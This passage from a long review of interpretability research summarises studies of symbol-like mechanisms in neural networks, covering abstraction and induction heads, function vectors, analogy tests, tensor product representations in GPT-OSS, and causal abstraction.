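They copied a head's activations from this text into the first one. If the activations carried only the word "ks", nothing would change, since "ks" is the answer to both texts. If the activations carried the stand-in B, the model should shift towards "ixe", which is wrong in both texts. To test retrieval heads, which should carry the word itself, they kept the rule the same and swapped the last two words.

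| Heads tested | Where the activations are copied | What differs in the second text |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Third word of each complete line | The rule |
| Symbolic induction | End of the text | The rule |
| Retrieval | End of the text | The order of the last two words |

In each case the expected shift is from "ks" to "ixe". A model gives every possible next token a number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The score for a head is

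[logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] after copying − [logit(ixe) − logit(ks)] before copying.

If "ks" leads by 6 before the change and by 5 after it, the head scores 1. A head can therefore have a clear effect without changing the answer by itself. Only a small share of Llama's heads had significant scores, and they appeared in the predicted order, from early layers to late. They also mostly attended to the predicted places.

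As the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring or random heads, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same drop.

Yang and colleagues ran the copying tests on 13 models in all, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and GPT-2 families. With ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was nearly perfect at the task and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly, and had very few symbol abstraction heads for A-B-A and none for A-B-B. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may need a larger model or more training data. A large model can't be essential for every task of this sort, because *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that a two-layer model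 learned to complete abstract templates when trained on them.

### An independent replication

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Gemma is the most informative because it learns the pattern slowly. Its accuracy on A-B-A was 17% after one example and 99% after ten. Most of the leading heads stayed the same as examples were added, but their effects grew by up to eight times.

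Wessel also gave Gemma two words to continue, with no examples, and it followed the A-B-A pattern 1% of the time. When Wessel copied in the activations of 16 heads from a text with ten A-B-A examples, that rose to 56%. Copying in activations from A-B-B examples instead raised the model's use of the A-B-B pattern from 8% to 73%. So the model already has the mechanism for applying either rule before it receives any examples, and the examples supply the rule.

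The ten-example texts ended in the same two words, so the retrieval heads' activations could have carried the answer and produced some of this gain. They can't account for all of it, because copying those activations alone gave only 18% on A-B-A.

### Traces of the words

Yang and colleagues found that the stand-ins keep some traces of the words they replace, unlike a program's variables. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads were similar mainly when they stood for the same variable, but they were also somewhat similar when the words were the same.

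A probe trained on these outputs distinguished A from B with over 98% accuracy, even in texts made of new words. Some part of the activations must therefore represent the variable the same way for different words. But the probe can't show whether the later heads use only that part.

In a better test, Wessel copied the induction heads' activations from a ten-example text into a one-example text. The ten-example text used either the same words as the one-example text or completely different ones. Activations from a text with different words can't contain the answer, so any improvement has to come from the rule. The table gives accuracy on A-B-A.

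| Model | Unchanged | Copied from the same words | Copied from different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

Using different words made no difference in Llama. In Gemma, different words produced about 69% of the gain, and in Qwen about 52%. The induction heads in Gemma and Qwen seem to carry a rule that works for any words, plus something specific to the words in the text.

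In an earlier version of their paper, Yang and colleagues wrote that Llama probably only approximates the three stages. In the final version, they leave this question open and add that people may be no different, since a problem's content affects human reasoning too.

### Relations that depend on the format

"Same as the first word" is a very simple relation. Language models also handle relations of meaning, such as the one between a word and its opposite, but the evidence for abstract stand-ins is weaker for these relations.

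Function vectors, such as the one that makes a model produce opposites, link the two. Yang and colleagues found that the heads that produce function vectors in Llama are largely the same as the symbolic induction heads (correlation 0.86). If those heads represent a relation abstractly, the vector for "opposite" should be much the same however the question is worded.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested seven relations in four Llama and Qwen models, using open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

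The researchers then looked for heads whose activations were similar whenever the relation was the same, even if the format differed. They added up the outputs of these heads to make "concept vectors". In each model, at most four of the top 20 heads for concept vectors were also among the top 20 for function vectors.

One example shows how the two vectors differ. The prompt mixed examples of opposites with translations into French, then gave the word "salty". Without an intervention, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The table shows which tokens rose most in probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added a vector for "opposite".

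| Questions the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open, French | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vectors were more consistent, but they had little effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation, whereas function vectors could start the task without any. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that language models form abstract representations of relations, but mostly produce their answers using other representations that are more tied to the prompt's format.

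This limits the claim about stand-ins but doesn't refute it. Yang and colleagues changed the words but kept the format fixed, so their heads may well not depend on the particular words but still depend on the layout of the examples. The function-vector heads also still affected answers when Opiełka and colleagues copied activations from one format to another, so the information they carry is not entirely specific to one format.

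At Leshinskaya and Webb's 2025 symposium, *Cognitively Inspired Interpretability in Large Neural Networks*, Opiełka and Stevenson reported that the heads with more abstract representations consistently represent opposites and translation, but not "comes before" and "comes after". They suggest that this limit may contribute to models' difficulties with more complex reasoning. They also found that a model can represent the right relation and still give a wrong answer, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the relation is missing.

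### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

A model that has an abstract rule for "comes after" should be able to apply it to an unfamiliar order. Researchers test this with letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m", because the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. The training data may include many such puzzles, so harder versions scramble the alphabet and give the new order in the prompt.

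Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such problems to people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest type, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models did much worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Across all alphabets, people averaged 75% and GPT-4 averaged 45%. The models could usually name the next letter in a scrambled alphabet when asked directly, but they often failed to use the new order in an analogy.

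A second test used grids of digits with one cell left blank. Replacing the digits with other symbols lowered GPT-4's score only slightly, from 81% to 79%. Moving the blank from its usual place in the bottom right corner cut the score to 48% but did not lower people's scores. This sensitivity to layout resembles the way function vectors change with the format of a question.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, defended the models and reported that they could also solve problems in scrambled alphabets. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) recount in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* that those models did better when they could run code to help with steps such as counting. This is good evidence that a model can work out what the analogy requires, but when it runs code, an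 external program carries out some of the steps.

Long and colleagues tested newer models on one scrambled alphabet, with six kinds of change to the letters. The letters were next to each other in the alphabet in some problems and two places apart in others.

| Model | Adjacent letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
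| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

With the wider spacing, four of the five models scored higher than the 51.5% that people scored in an earlier study. The weakness that Lewis and Mitchell found is therefore not a permanent limit of language models, but at least one model still has it, and an average score can hide it. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 62.7% with the wider spacing but could repair a sequence with one wrong letter in only 3% of cases.

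These scores don't show how the models found their answers. On adjacent letters, GPT-5.4 scored 89.3% with low reasoning effort and 99.2% with high. Higher effort generally lets a model write more steps before it answers, so some of its success may come from written reasoning rather than from heads like those in Llama. Researchers outside OpenAI can't check this because the model's activations aren't public.

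### From one pattern to reasoning in general

Yang and colleagues conclude that "emergent reasoning in neural networks depends on the emergence of symbolic mechanisms." They see the result as partly confirming Fodor and Pylyshyn, since the network solved the task by developing a form of symbol processing, but also as evidence against the view that such mechanisms have to be built in. A survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), likewise describes the three stages as evidence about reasoning in transformers generally.

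The claim is well supported for A-B-A and A-B-B. The copying tests change the answer in the predicted direction, removing the heads destroys the ability, and Wessel found the same stages in other models. The evidence is weaker for other tasks. Yang and colleagues extended the copying tests to letter strings in the normal alphabet and to opposites and synonyms, and found all three kinds of head in roughly the same order. But they defined each kind by where they copied activations and what differed between the texts. Any model that solves such a task has to work out the relation and then produce a particular word, so finding some heads that affect each step is less surprising than the detailed match for A-B-A.

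The heads also differ between tasks. Symbolic induction scores for opposites and synonyms had a correlation of −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other. The abstraction heads' scores on the A-B-A task and letter strings correlated only weakly, at 0.20. Similarly, Wessel found that in Gemma the leading induction and retrieval heads were the same for both tasks but the abstraction heads were different. These models seem to have several partly separate mechanisms for binding variables, rather than the single routine a programmer would write and reuse.

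Letter strings need a step beyond the three stages. To turn "i j k" into "i j l", a model must retrieve the k and then change it to the next letter. In Llama, the retrieval heads seem to fetch the letter, and the MLPs in later layers then seem to advance it. The A-B-A task is complete once the word is retrieved, and Wessel describes it as essentially a three-column table with a copying operation.

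A model may not need symbolic heads to predict some patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary induction heads can predict repeated sequences with a nested structure, with help from other heads that match the preceding context. The paper leaves open whether this mechanism would be enough for abstract relations. But it shows that a model can pick up fairly complicated structure from its input by matching literal tokens, so success on a pattern task isn't by itself evidence of symbols inside the network.

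## Replacing a network's representations with a symbolic formula

The studies of addition, variable binding and A-B-A patterns each traced one mechanism through a network. Another approach is to guess the form of the whole activation vector. If the activations for "cats chase dogs" consist of three words bound to three roles, a formula should calculate them from the words and roles. The network should then work just as well with the calculated activations as with its own. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested this on small networks and large language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

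### Multiplying fillers by roles

The formula goes back to a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who is also one of the authors of the new study. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) describes his method as an early answer to the challenge that critics such as Fodor and Pylyshyn had set for neural networks. Every filler has a vector, and so does every role. To bind the two, one multiplies each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's. An example in McCoy's slides *Bridging the Divide Between Linguistics and NLP* (2025) binds the filler (9, 5) to the role (10, 100, 1000):

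| | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9** | 90 | 900 | 9000 |
| **5** | 50 | 500 | 5000 |

The six products together form the tensor product of the two vectors, written f ⊗ r. Adding the tensor products of every filler with its role gives a tensor product representation of the whole structure.

The simplest case is a pair of letters. Let A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the role "first" be (1, 0) and the role "second" be (0, 1). Then

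CA = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1)

AC = 1 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (1, 3).

Plain addition gives 4 for both, so it loses the order of the letters, just as it did with "cats chase dogs".

The role vectors don't have to be perpendicular. If "second" is (1, 1) instead, CA becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (4, 1). Recovering the first letter requires a vector whose dot product is 1 with "first" and 0 with "second". The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions, and its dot product with CA is 4 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 3, which is C. This step is called unbinding, and it is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* applies the same idea to variables, binding a variable's vector to a value's vector to store the value and unbinding them to retrieve it.

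McCoy and colleagues add one more step, which gives the full formula for an activation vector E:

E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Σ sums the products over all the pairs. W is a grid of numbers that stretches and rotates the sum, and b shifts it. For example, if W and b together turn (x, y) into (2x + y, y − x + 4), CA changes from (3, 1) to (7, 2), and AC from (1, 3) to (5, 6). A network can easily undo this change, so a vector can have a symbolic structure even when people can't recognize the letters in its numbers.

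W also makes the result the same size as the network's activation vectors. Multiplying each number in a 100-number filler vector by each number in a 50-number role vector gives 5,000 products, but each activation vector in GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, has only 2,880 numbers.

### Fitting the formula to a network that reverses lists

The method for testing the formula is called DISCOVER. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced it on recurrent networks. It has three steps:

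1. Researchers take a trained network and propose a set of fillers and roles for its inputs.
2. They adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's activations.
3. They put the formula's output in place of the activations, let the rest of the network run, and count how often it still gives the entire correct answer.

The main example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. The network's encoder reads the letters and produces a vector of 64 numbers. Its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector alone, so the vector must contain both the letters and their order. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, and all ten correctly reversed every list in a test set of new examples.

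They then compared five ideas about what the roles might be:

| Roles | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the start | second | 6 |
| Position from the end | third from last | 6 |
| Two-way position | second from the start and third from last | 21 |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 |
| No positions | present | 1 |

With two-way positions, the decoder gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in every copy. Positions from the end did nearly as well, but positions from the start did badly, which makes sense because the decoder has to begin with the last letter. The 729 neighbour roles did worse than the 21 two-way positions, even though they gave the formula far more numbers to adjust, so the number of roles alone doesn't explain a good fit.

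The formula is also quite restrictive. With positions from the start, changing the first letter from Q to V has to change the vector by the same amount in every list:

E(Q M Z) − E(Q S) + E(V S) = E(V M Z).

Nothing in the design of a neural network forces it to obey this equation, which makes a close fit informative.

The result was similar in four kinds of network, including transformers, that learned to copy lists, reverse them, or take letters alternately from the two ends. With two-way positions, average accuracy was 97.3% in the worst of the twelve combinations of network and task and above 99% in the rest. As a control, McCoy and colleagues trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order is irrelevant. The formula without positions, which had failed on the other tasks, did reasonably well on this one, so networks seem to learn this structure mainly when their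 task requires it.

### Whole sentences at the full stop

A language model produces a vector for every token at each layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore used the vectors at the full stop, the first token at which the model has received the whole sentence. They took these vectors from five layers in each of seven open models: Gemma 3 27B, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12B, Qwen3-14B, OLMo 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B.

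The researchers first trained a small transformer to reconstruct the preceding text, word for word, from the full stop's activations. It was always right on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet." Its accuracy was usually above 85% on lists of three to five nouns, and above 50% on longer sentences with varied grammar. They then gave this transformer the formula's output instead. When the formula used the roles subject, verb and object, the transformer remained perfect on the simple sentences. When the formula used two-way positions, the transformer did about as well on the lists as with the real activations, and often much better on the longer sentences.

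The choice of roles mattered here too. For the lists, McCoy and colleagues also used the previous word as each word's role. These roles are enough to reconstruct any list without repeated words, but all 301 of them together did much worse than 12 two-way positions. On the longer sentences, two-way positions also did better than grammatical roles, even when the researchers trained the transformer to write out a grammatical analysis. The activations at the full stop apparently represent word order more than grammar.

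This experiment can't show that the language models use the structure, because a separate transformer did the reading. The formula also leaves out part of what is in the activations. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) fitted it to three language models' activations on simple sentences. It explained over 60% of the variation in each, compared with over 90% in models designed to represent a text as one vector. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences, the formula explained about 94% of the variation, and the decoder was right 99.97% of the time when given the formula's output. A network can therefore behave almost normally with that output even though the formula misses some of the variation, perhaps because the missing part doesn't matter for the task.

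### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To find out whether a language model uses the structure itself, McCoy and colleagues put the formula's output back into GPT-OSS-20b while it worked on six tasks:

| Task | Simplified example | Correct answer | GPT-OSS's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | above 96% |
| Syllogisms | No agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are agents. | 76% |
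| Running code | Add Q to the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | above 96% |
| Passive voice | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 94% |
| Present tense | The spies helped the poet. | The spies help the poet. | above 96% |
| Questions | The spy will help the poet. | Will the spy help the poet? | above 96% |

They fitted one formula for each of the model's 25 layers and used it to replace that layer's activations for every token in the problem and for the formatting tokens after it. They kept the real activations only for the instructions and worked examples, which were the same every time. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the replaced activations. Its accuracy stayed close to normal on all six tasks. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic.

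The most successful roles were specific to each task and allowed each token's vector to contain all the earlier tokens as well as its own. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" contains "The", "spy" and "helped". The role of "spy" in that vector combines its own position, subject noun, with the position of "helped", verb. At "poet", the role of "spy" combines subject noun with object noun instead. Formulas in which each token's vector contained only its own word did worse, so GPT-OSS must spread information about a word over the tokens that follow it.

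The formula adds up one contribution from each token and doesn't solve the problems itself. In 7 + −6 × 3, for example, it has no separate term for −18, the product that the calculation needs. GPT-OSS has to compute that product from the replaced activations as it writes its answer. If its own activations normally contain part of the calculation by then, replacing them would remove it, which could be why performance fell most on arithmetic.

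### Moving "clever" from the object to the subject

Replacing whole vectors leaves open whether GPT-OSS treats the parts separately. Because the formula is a sum, researchers can subtract one role-filler pair and add another:

```
  activations for "The spy helped the clever poet"
− "clever" as an adjective of the object
+ "clever" as an adjective of the subject
= activations for "The clever spy helped the poet"
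```

If GPT-OSS relies on these parts, it should now respond as if the spy had been the clever one. In the passive-voice task, it should write that the poet was helped by the clever spy. Most of the earlier studies intervened by copying activations from another text, but here the formula supplies both the vector to subtract and the vector to add.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average success rate was 90.3%. Some of the results were:

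| Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Change one number in a sum, such as 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in a sum | 97.8% |
| Change which function a program calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one list in a program to another | 95% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

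An edit usually has to change the vectors at several tokens. To turn "spy" into "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet", the researchers changed the vectors at "spy", the three words after it and the full stop. When they changed only the vector at the edited word, replacing a word still worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about structure across the sentence.

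The edits might work just by changing a word's place in the sequence. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places but change the sentence's structure differently. Take these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, "popular" can move from the fifth word to the eighth, where it describes the librarian. But the librarian is the object of the first sentence and part of a prepositional phrase in the second. If only word order mattered, the edit for one sentence should also work on the other. In the present-tense task, the matching edit always worked for this pair and the mismatched edit never did. The difference was smaller with relative clauses. In the least clear case, mismatched edits worked 39% and 61%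 of the time, while matching edits worked 98% and 100% of the time. GPT-OSS's representation of grammar is therefore partly mixed with word order.

### Combinations left out of the fitting

A less interesting possible explanation for a good fit is that the network has a separate, unrelated vector for each word in each role, the arrangement that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized. The formula can fit this arrangement because W can hold a separate vector for every pair if the filler and role vectors are long enough.

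McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem with two artificial networks whose structure they knew. One encoded lists with a tensor product representation, and the other used a random vector for each pair. DISCOVER fitted both well on ordinary test lists.

They told the two apart by leaving some letter-position pairs out when they fitted the formula. For example, they might fit it to lists with C in other positions but never in third place. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the formula can compute the vector for "C in third place" from what it has learned about C and about third place. As expected, the formula handled the missing pairs well in the first artificial network and failed completely in the second.

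The researchers compared the formula with a demanding baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W and the pairs for A, C and D are new. A formula with no systematic binding could still place M, Q and W, and it might encode that the other three letters are somewhere in the list. It would then have to assign those letters to the three gaps at random. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to fill the gaps, so it would be right one time in six. In general, the baseline for n new pairs is 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs, 4.2% for four and 0.8% for five.

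For larger numbers of new pairs, the formula scored well above this baseline in eleven of the twelve combinations of small network and task, in all seven language models at the full stop, and in five of GPT-OSS's six tasks. The exceptions were GPT-OSS's arithmetic and a small transformer that interleaved letters. In a preliminary test with two new pairs, the formula scored 43% on arithmetic, below the 50% baseline. The successful edits to sums therefore don't establish that GPT-OSS combines numbers and positions systematically.

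These results depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. In preliminary tests on Gemma, Llama and OLMo with five new pairs, accuracy was 0% without the penalty and 86% to 90% with it. Without it, the formula can learn a separate vector for each pair it receives, and those vectors don't help with new pairs. The penalty favors formulas built from shared parts, but the artificial network with random vectors shows that such a formula can't be learned when the vectors have no shared parts.

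*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) used a different method to find shared parts in a transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. Earlier probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a piece of the current player, or hold a piece of the opponent, so those probes used one direction for each combination of square and state, or 64 × 3 = 192 directions. The new probe has one vector for each square and one for each of the three states, and combines them by multiplication. It was also 99% accurate, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304.

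Lee and colleagues then edited the board by subtracting a square's old state and adding a new one. The network's predicted legal moves changed to fit the new board with almost no errors, even after edits to several squares. Edits made with the old probes worked about as well, so these results aren't evidence for one description over the other. Better evidence for the shared parts is that the 192 directions can be calculated almost exactly from the new probe. Similarly, Zhang and McCoy calculated probes for subjects and for objects from a single formula with one shared set of word vectors, and these probes largely matched the accuracy of ones trained separately.

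### What the researchers supply

DISCOVER has to be given the roles. For the GPT-OSS tasks, McCoy and colleagues wrote rules that assign every token a role, such as "the negative second number after a plus sign" or "the quantifier in the third possible conclusion". For the language tasks, the rules identify the subject and object, which is part of the analysis that GPT-OSS has to do itself. The good fit shows that these labels correspond to something in the activations, but GPT-OSS may compute it by steps quite different from the rules.

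This also limits the method's use. All the inputs came from templates, so their structure was known in advance, and a simple program could have solved every task perfectly. Nobody has a complete set of rules for ordinary text. In 2020, the same four researchers published a version of DISCOVER that learns the roles, but applied it to a much smaller recurrent network.

The formula can also contain information that the network lacks. If a network records only positions from the start, a formula with positions counted from both the start and the end can still fit it perfectly by ignoring those from the end. The formulas for GPT-OSS use the same list of roles at all 25 layers, although different layers probably contain different information. To find out exactly what the network represents, researchers would have to remove roles until the fit got worse. McCoy and colleagues didn't do this, because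 they wanted to know whether any such formula would work.

The study also doesn't explain how a network produces these vectors, which McCoy and colleagues compare to describing a feather without studying how it grows. Most networks have no component that calculates tensor products, so attention heads and other parts must produce the same structure in some other way. The binding tags that Feng and Steinhardt found could be part of that process, but nobody has shown a connection. The structure could also come from a different binding operation. Researchers have proposed several since 1990, and the formula can reproduce all the major ones with suitable choices of vectors and W.

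### When the formula works better than the activations

On the longer sentences, the transformer trained to reconstruct text from the full stop's activations was more accurate when given the formula's output instead. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, its accuracy was 71% with the real activations and 96% with the formula's output.

McCoy and colleagues attribute this to noise. Suppose a network's code for CA is (3, 1), but the network sometimes produces (2.4, 1.2). A reader that has learned to choose the nearest letters would interpret this as BA. The formula always gives exactly (3, 1), which the same reader interprets correctly. On this account, the transformer learned the symbolic code from imperfect examples and then performed better when given exact ones. The code must be present in the activations in some form, or the transformer couldn't have learned to rely on it.

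The comparison favours the formula, however, because the formula receives the words and their positions as input. If the activations at the full stop no longer encode a word at all, the formula restores it. Some of the 25-point gain may therefore come from restored information rather than from less noise. In either case, the 96% describes an idealized version of GPT-OSS's representation, and the 71% is closer to what the model has available at that token.

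Based on this result, McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism in the old dispute over symbols. This position, which Smolensky took in 1988, holds that networks approach a symbol system but in practice reach it only approximately. McCoy and colleagues reject the view that the success of neural networks makes symbols unnecessary, since the networks developed symbolic structure without having it built in. They also reject the view that a network that behaves symbolically must simply be running a symbol system. They leave open whether more training, a larger network or less noise would bring a network closer to one.

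They also cite the edits' 90.3% success rate, because a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. This evidence is weaker, since an edit can also fail if the researchers chose slightly wrong roles or fitted the formula poorly. The result at the full stop fits better with other studies' findings, such as the carry in Qwen3-4B that drifts between 0 and 1.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the imperfections could help a network combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language, which symbolic programs handle badly. A network's symbols might also tolerate some kinds of damage better than a program's. The study doesn't test either idea, because all its tasks have exact rules.

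A related puzzle is why networks with such systematic representations often fail to generalize systematically. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. DISCOVER's test with missing pairs doesn't contradict this, because the researchers withheld those pairs only from the formula, and the network had already trained on them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may organize the combinations a network has seen into a regular pattern without extending that pattern to new ones. They illustrate this with an older system that stores one vector per word. Its vectors can form a pattern in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But if "queen" never appears in the training text, training doesn't move its vector into the right place.

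## How far a symbolic description of a network can be trusted

Researchers have described networks as containing counters, carries, binding tags and stand-ins for words. Each description claims that the network uses some variable, and the evidence varies in strength.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss this question using a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. For example, the answer is yes for a diamond and a square next to a smile and a frown, but no if the second pair is two smiles. An obvious method is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. A network that works this way has a variable for whether the objects in the second pair match.

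A small network adapted from one in their paper does the task with numbers. For the second pair, one unit gives the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, and another gives the amount by which the second exceeds the first. A negative amount counts as 0. The units are therefore 0 and 3 for the pair (4, 7), and both are 0 for (6, 6). Two more units do the same for the first pair. Later layers add up each pair's units to get the differences d₁ and d₂, and compute

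score = |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99 × (d₁ + d₂).

The network answers yes if the score is 0 or less. For (2, 5) and (4, 7), both differences are 3 and the score is −5.94, so the answer is yes. For (2, 5) and (6, 6), the score is 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, so the answer is no.

### Decoding, intervention and prediction

Decoding a variable with a probe is the weakest evidence that the network uses it, because a probe can decode a property the network ignores just as well as one it uses. A probe could decode from the second pair of units whether the numbers match, because both units are 0 when they do. It could also decode which number is larger, because only the unit for that number is active when they differ. But the later layers add the two units together, so the network's answer never depends on which number is larger.

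Interventions distinguish the two. Swapping the values of the second pair's units reverses which number is larger but doesn't change the answer. Replacing the 0 and 3 from (4, 7) with the 0 and 0 from (6, 6) changes the answer from yes to no, as if the second pair matched. Geiger and colleagues add that a representation must be able to be wrong. The second pair's units meet this condition because, after the replacement, they represent 4 and 7 as equal and the network gives the wrong answer.

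The most demanding test is whether the description predicts what the network does with new kinds of input. If the network compares the numbers in each pair, it should work for any numbers. Given (0, 1) and (0, 0.001), it should answer yes, since neither pair matches. But the score is 0.999 − 0.991 = 0.008, so it answers no. The same thing happens whenever neither pair matches and one difference is more than 199 times the other. Testing only 0s and 1s would not reveal this failure, because the description agrees perfectly with the network in every intervention on those inputs.

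We can describe the failure as a variable in the network for "the second pair match" that is sometimes wrong, or as a variable for "the second difference is tiny compared with the first" that is always right. The second description fits the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues point out that a simpler, less accurate description can still explain more, for example if it predicts more behaviour or if training tends to correct the exceptions. Nothing corrects the exceptions in this small network, so the second description is better for anyone who needs to know when the network will fail.

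A description of what a person or a language model has learned can be tested on new cases. A child who has learned sameness from a task with shapes and faces should also be able to solve the task with arrows pointing up and down. If she can't, she has learned something narrower. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located inside language models helped predict whether the models would get variants of a task right, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Tang and colleagues' account of removal tags passed such a test by predicting mistakes on texts that the standard test had left out.

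An average score can hide the inputs that a description fits badly. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), interventions at a proposed location for one logical variable, o₅, gave the predicted result about 78% of the time. The paper grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them gave the predicted result, and found that the description fitted one group well and another badly. In the first group, two other variables, o₁ and o₂, were mostly not both true, so o₅ could be calculated by copying a single value, o₃. In the second group, o₁ and o₂ were mostly both true, so copying o₃ was no longer enough. The successful interventions therefore came largely from cases that didn't need the full calculation.

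### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a general definition of when an algorithm correctly describes a network under intervention. The algorithm is a set of variables, each calculated from others by a fixed rule. For the two pairs, the variables are the four inputs, B₁ for "the first pair match", B₂ for "the second pair match", and an answer that is yes when B₁ and B₂ have the same value.

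A mapping called τ translates the network's activations into values of these variables. In the small network, it translates the second pair's units into "B₂ is true" if they are equal and "B₂ is false" otherwise. Another mapping, ω, translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

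τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i).

The earlier intervention meets this condition:

| | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 5) and (4, 7) give a score of −5.94: yes | B₁ false, B₂ false: yes |
| Intervention | Set the second pair's units to 0 and 0 | Set B₂ to true |
| After | The score is 0.03: no | B₁ false, B₂ true: no |

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Suppose one unit holds s + t and another holds s − t. Neither unit holds s, but their average does, so changing s alone requires changing both units by the same amount. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained on the two-pairs task found no separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂. The researchers found the variables once they rotated the layer's activations, which means describing the same vectors along new axes.

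Distributed alignment search automatically searches for the right axes. A training procedure adjusts the mapping until swapping part of the mapped activations between two inputs has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Researchers then test the mapping on new pairs of inputs and measure the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output. Guessing would score about 50% on a yes-or-no task.

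### A mapping that fits anything

Nothing in the definition limits the mapping to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if it can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from actual inputs, which are the kind researchers normally use, and it makes five assumptions:

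- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The algorithm fits into the network, with enough units in the right order for all its variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable in practice, though they acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

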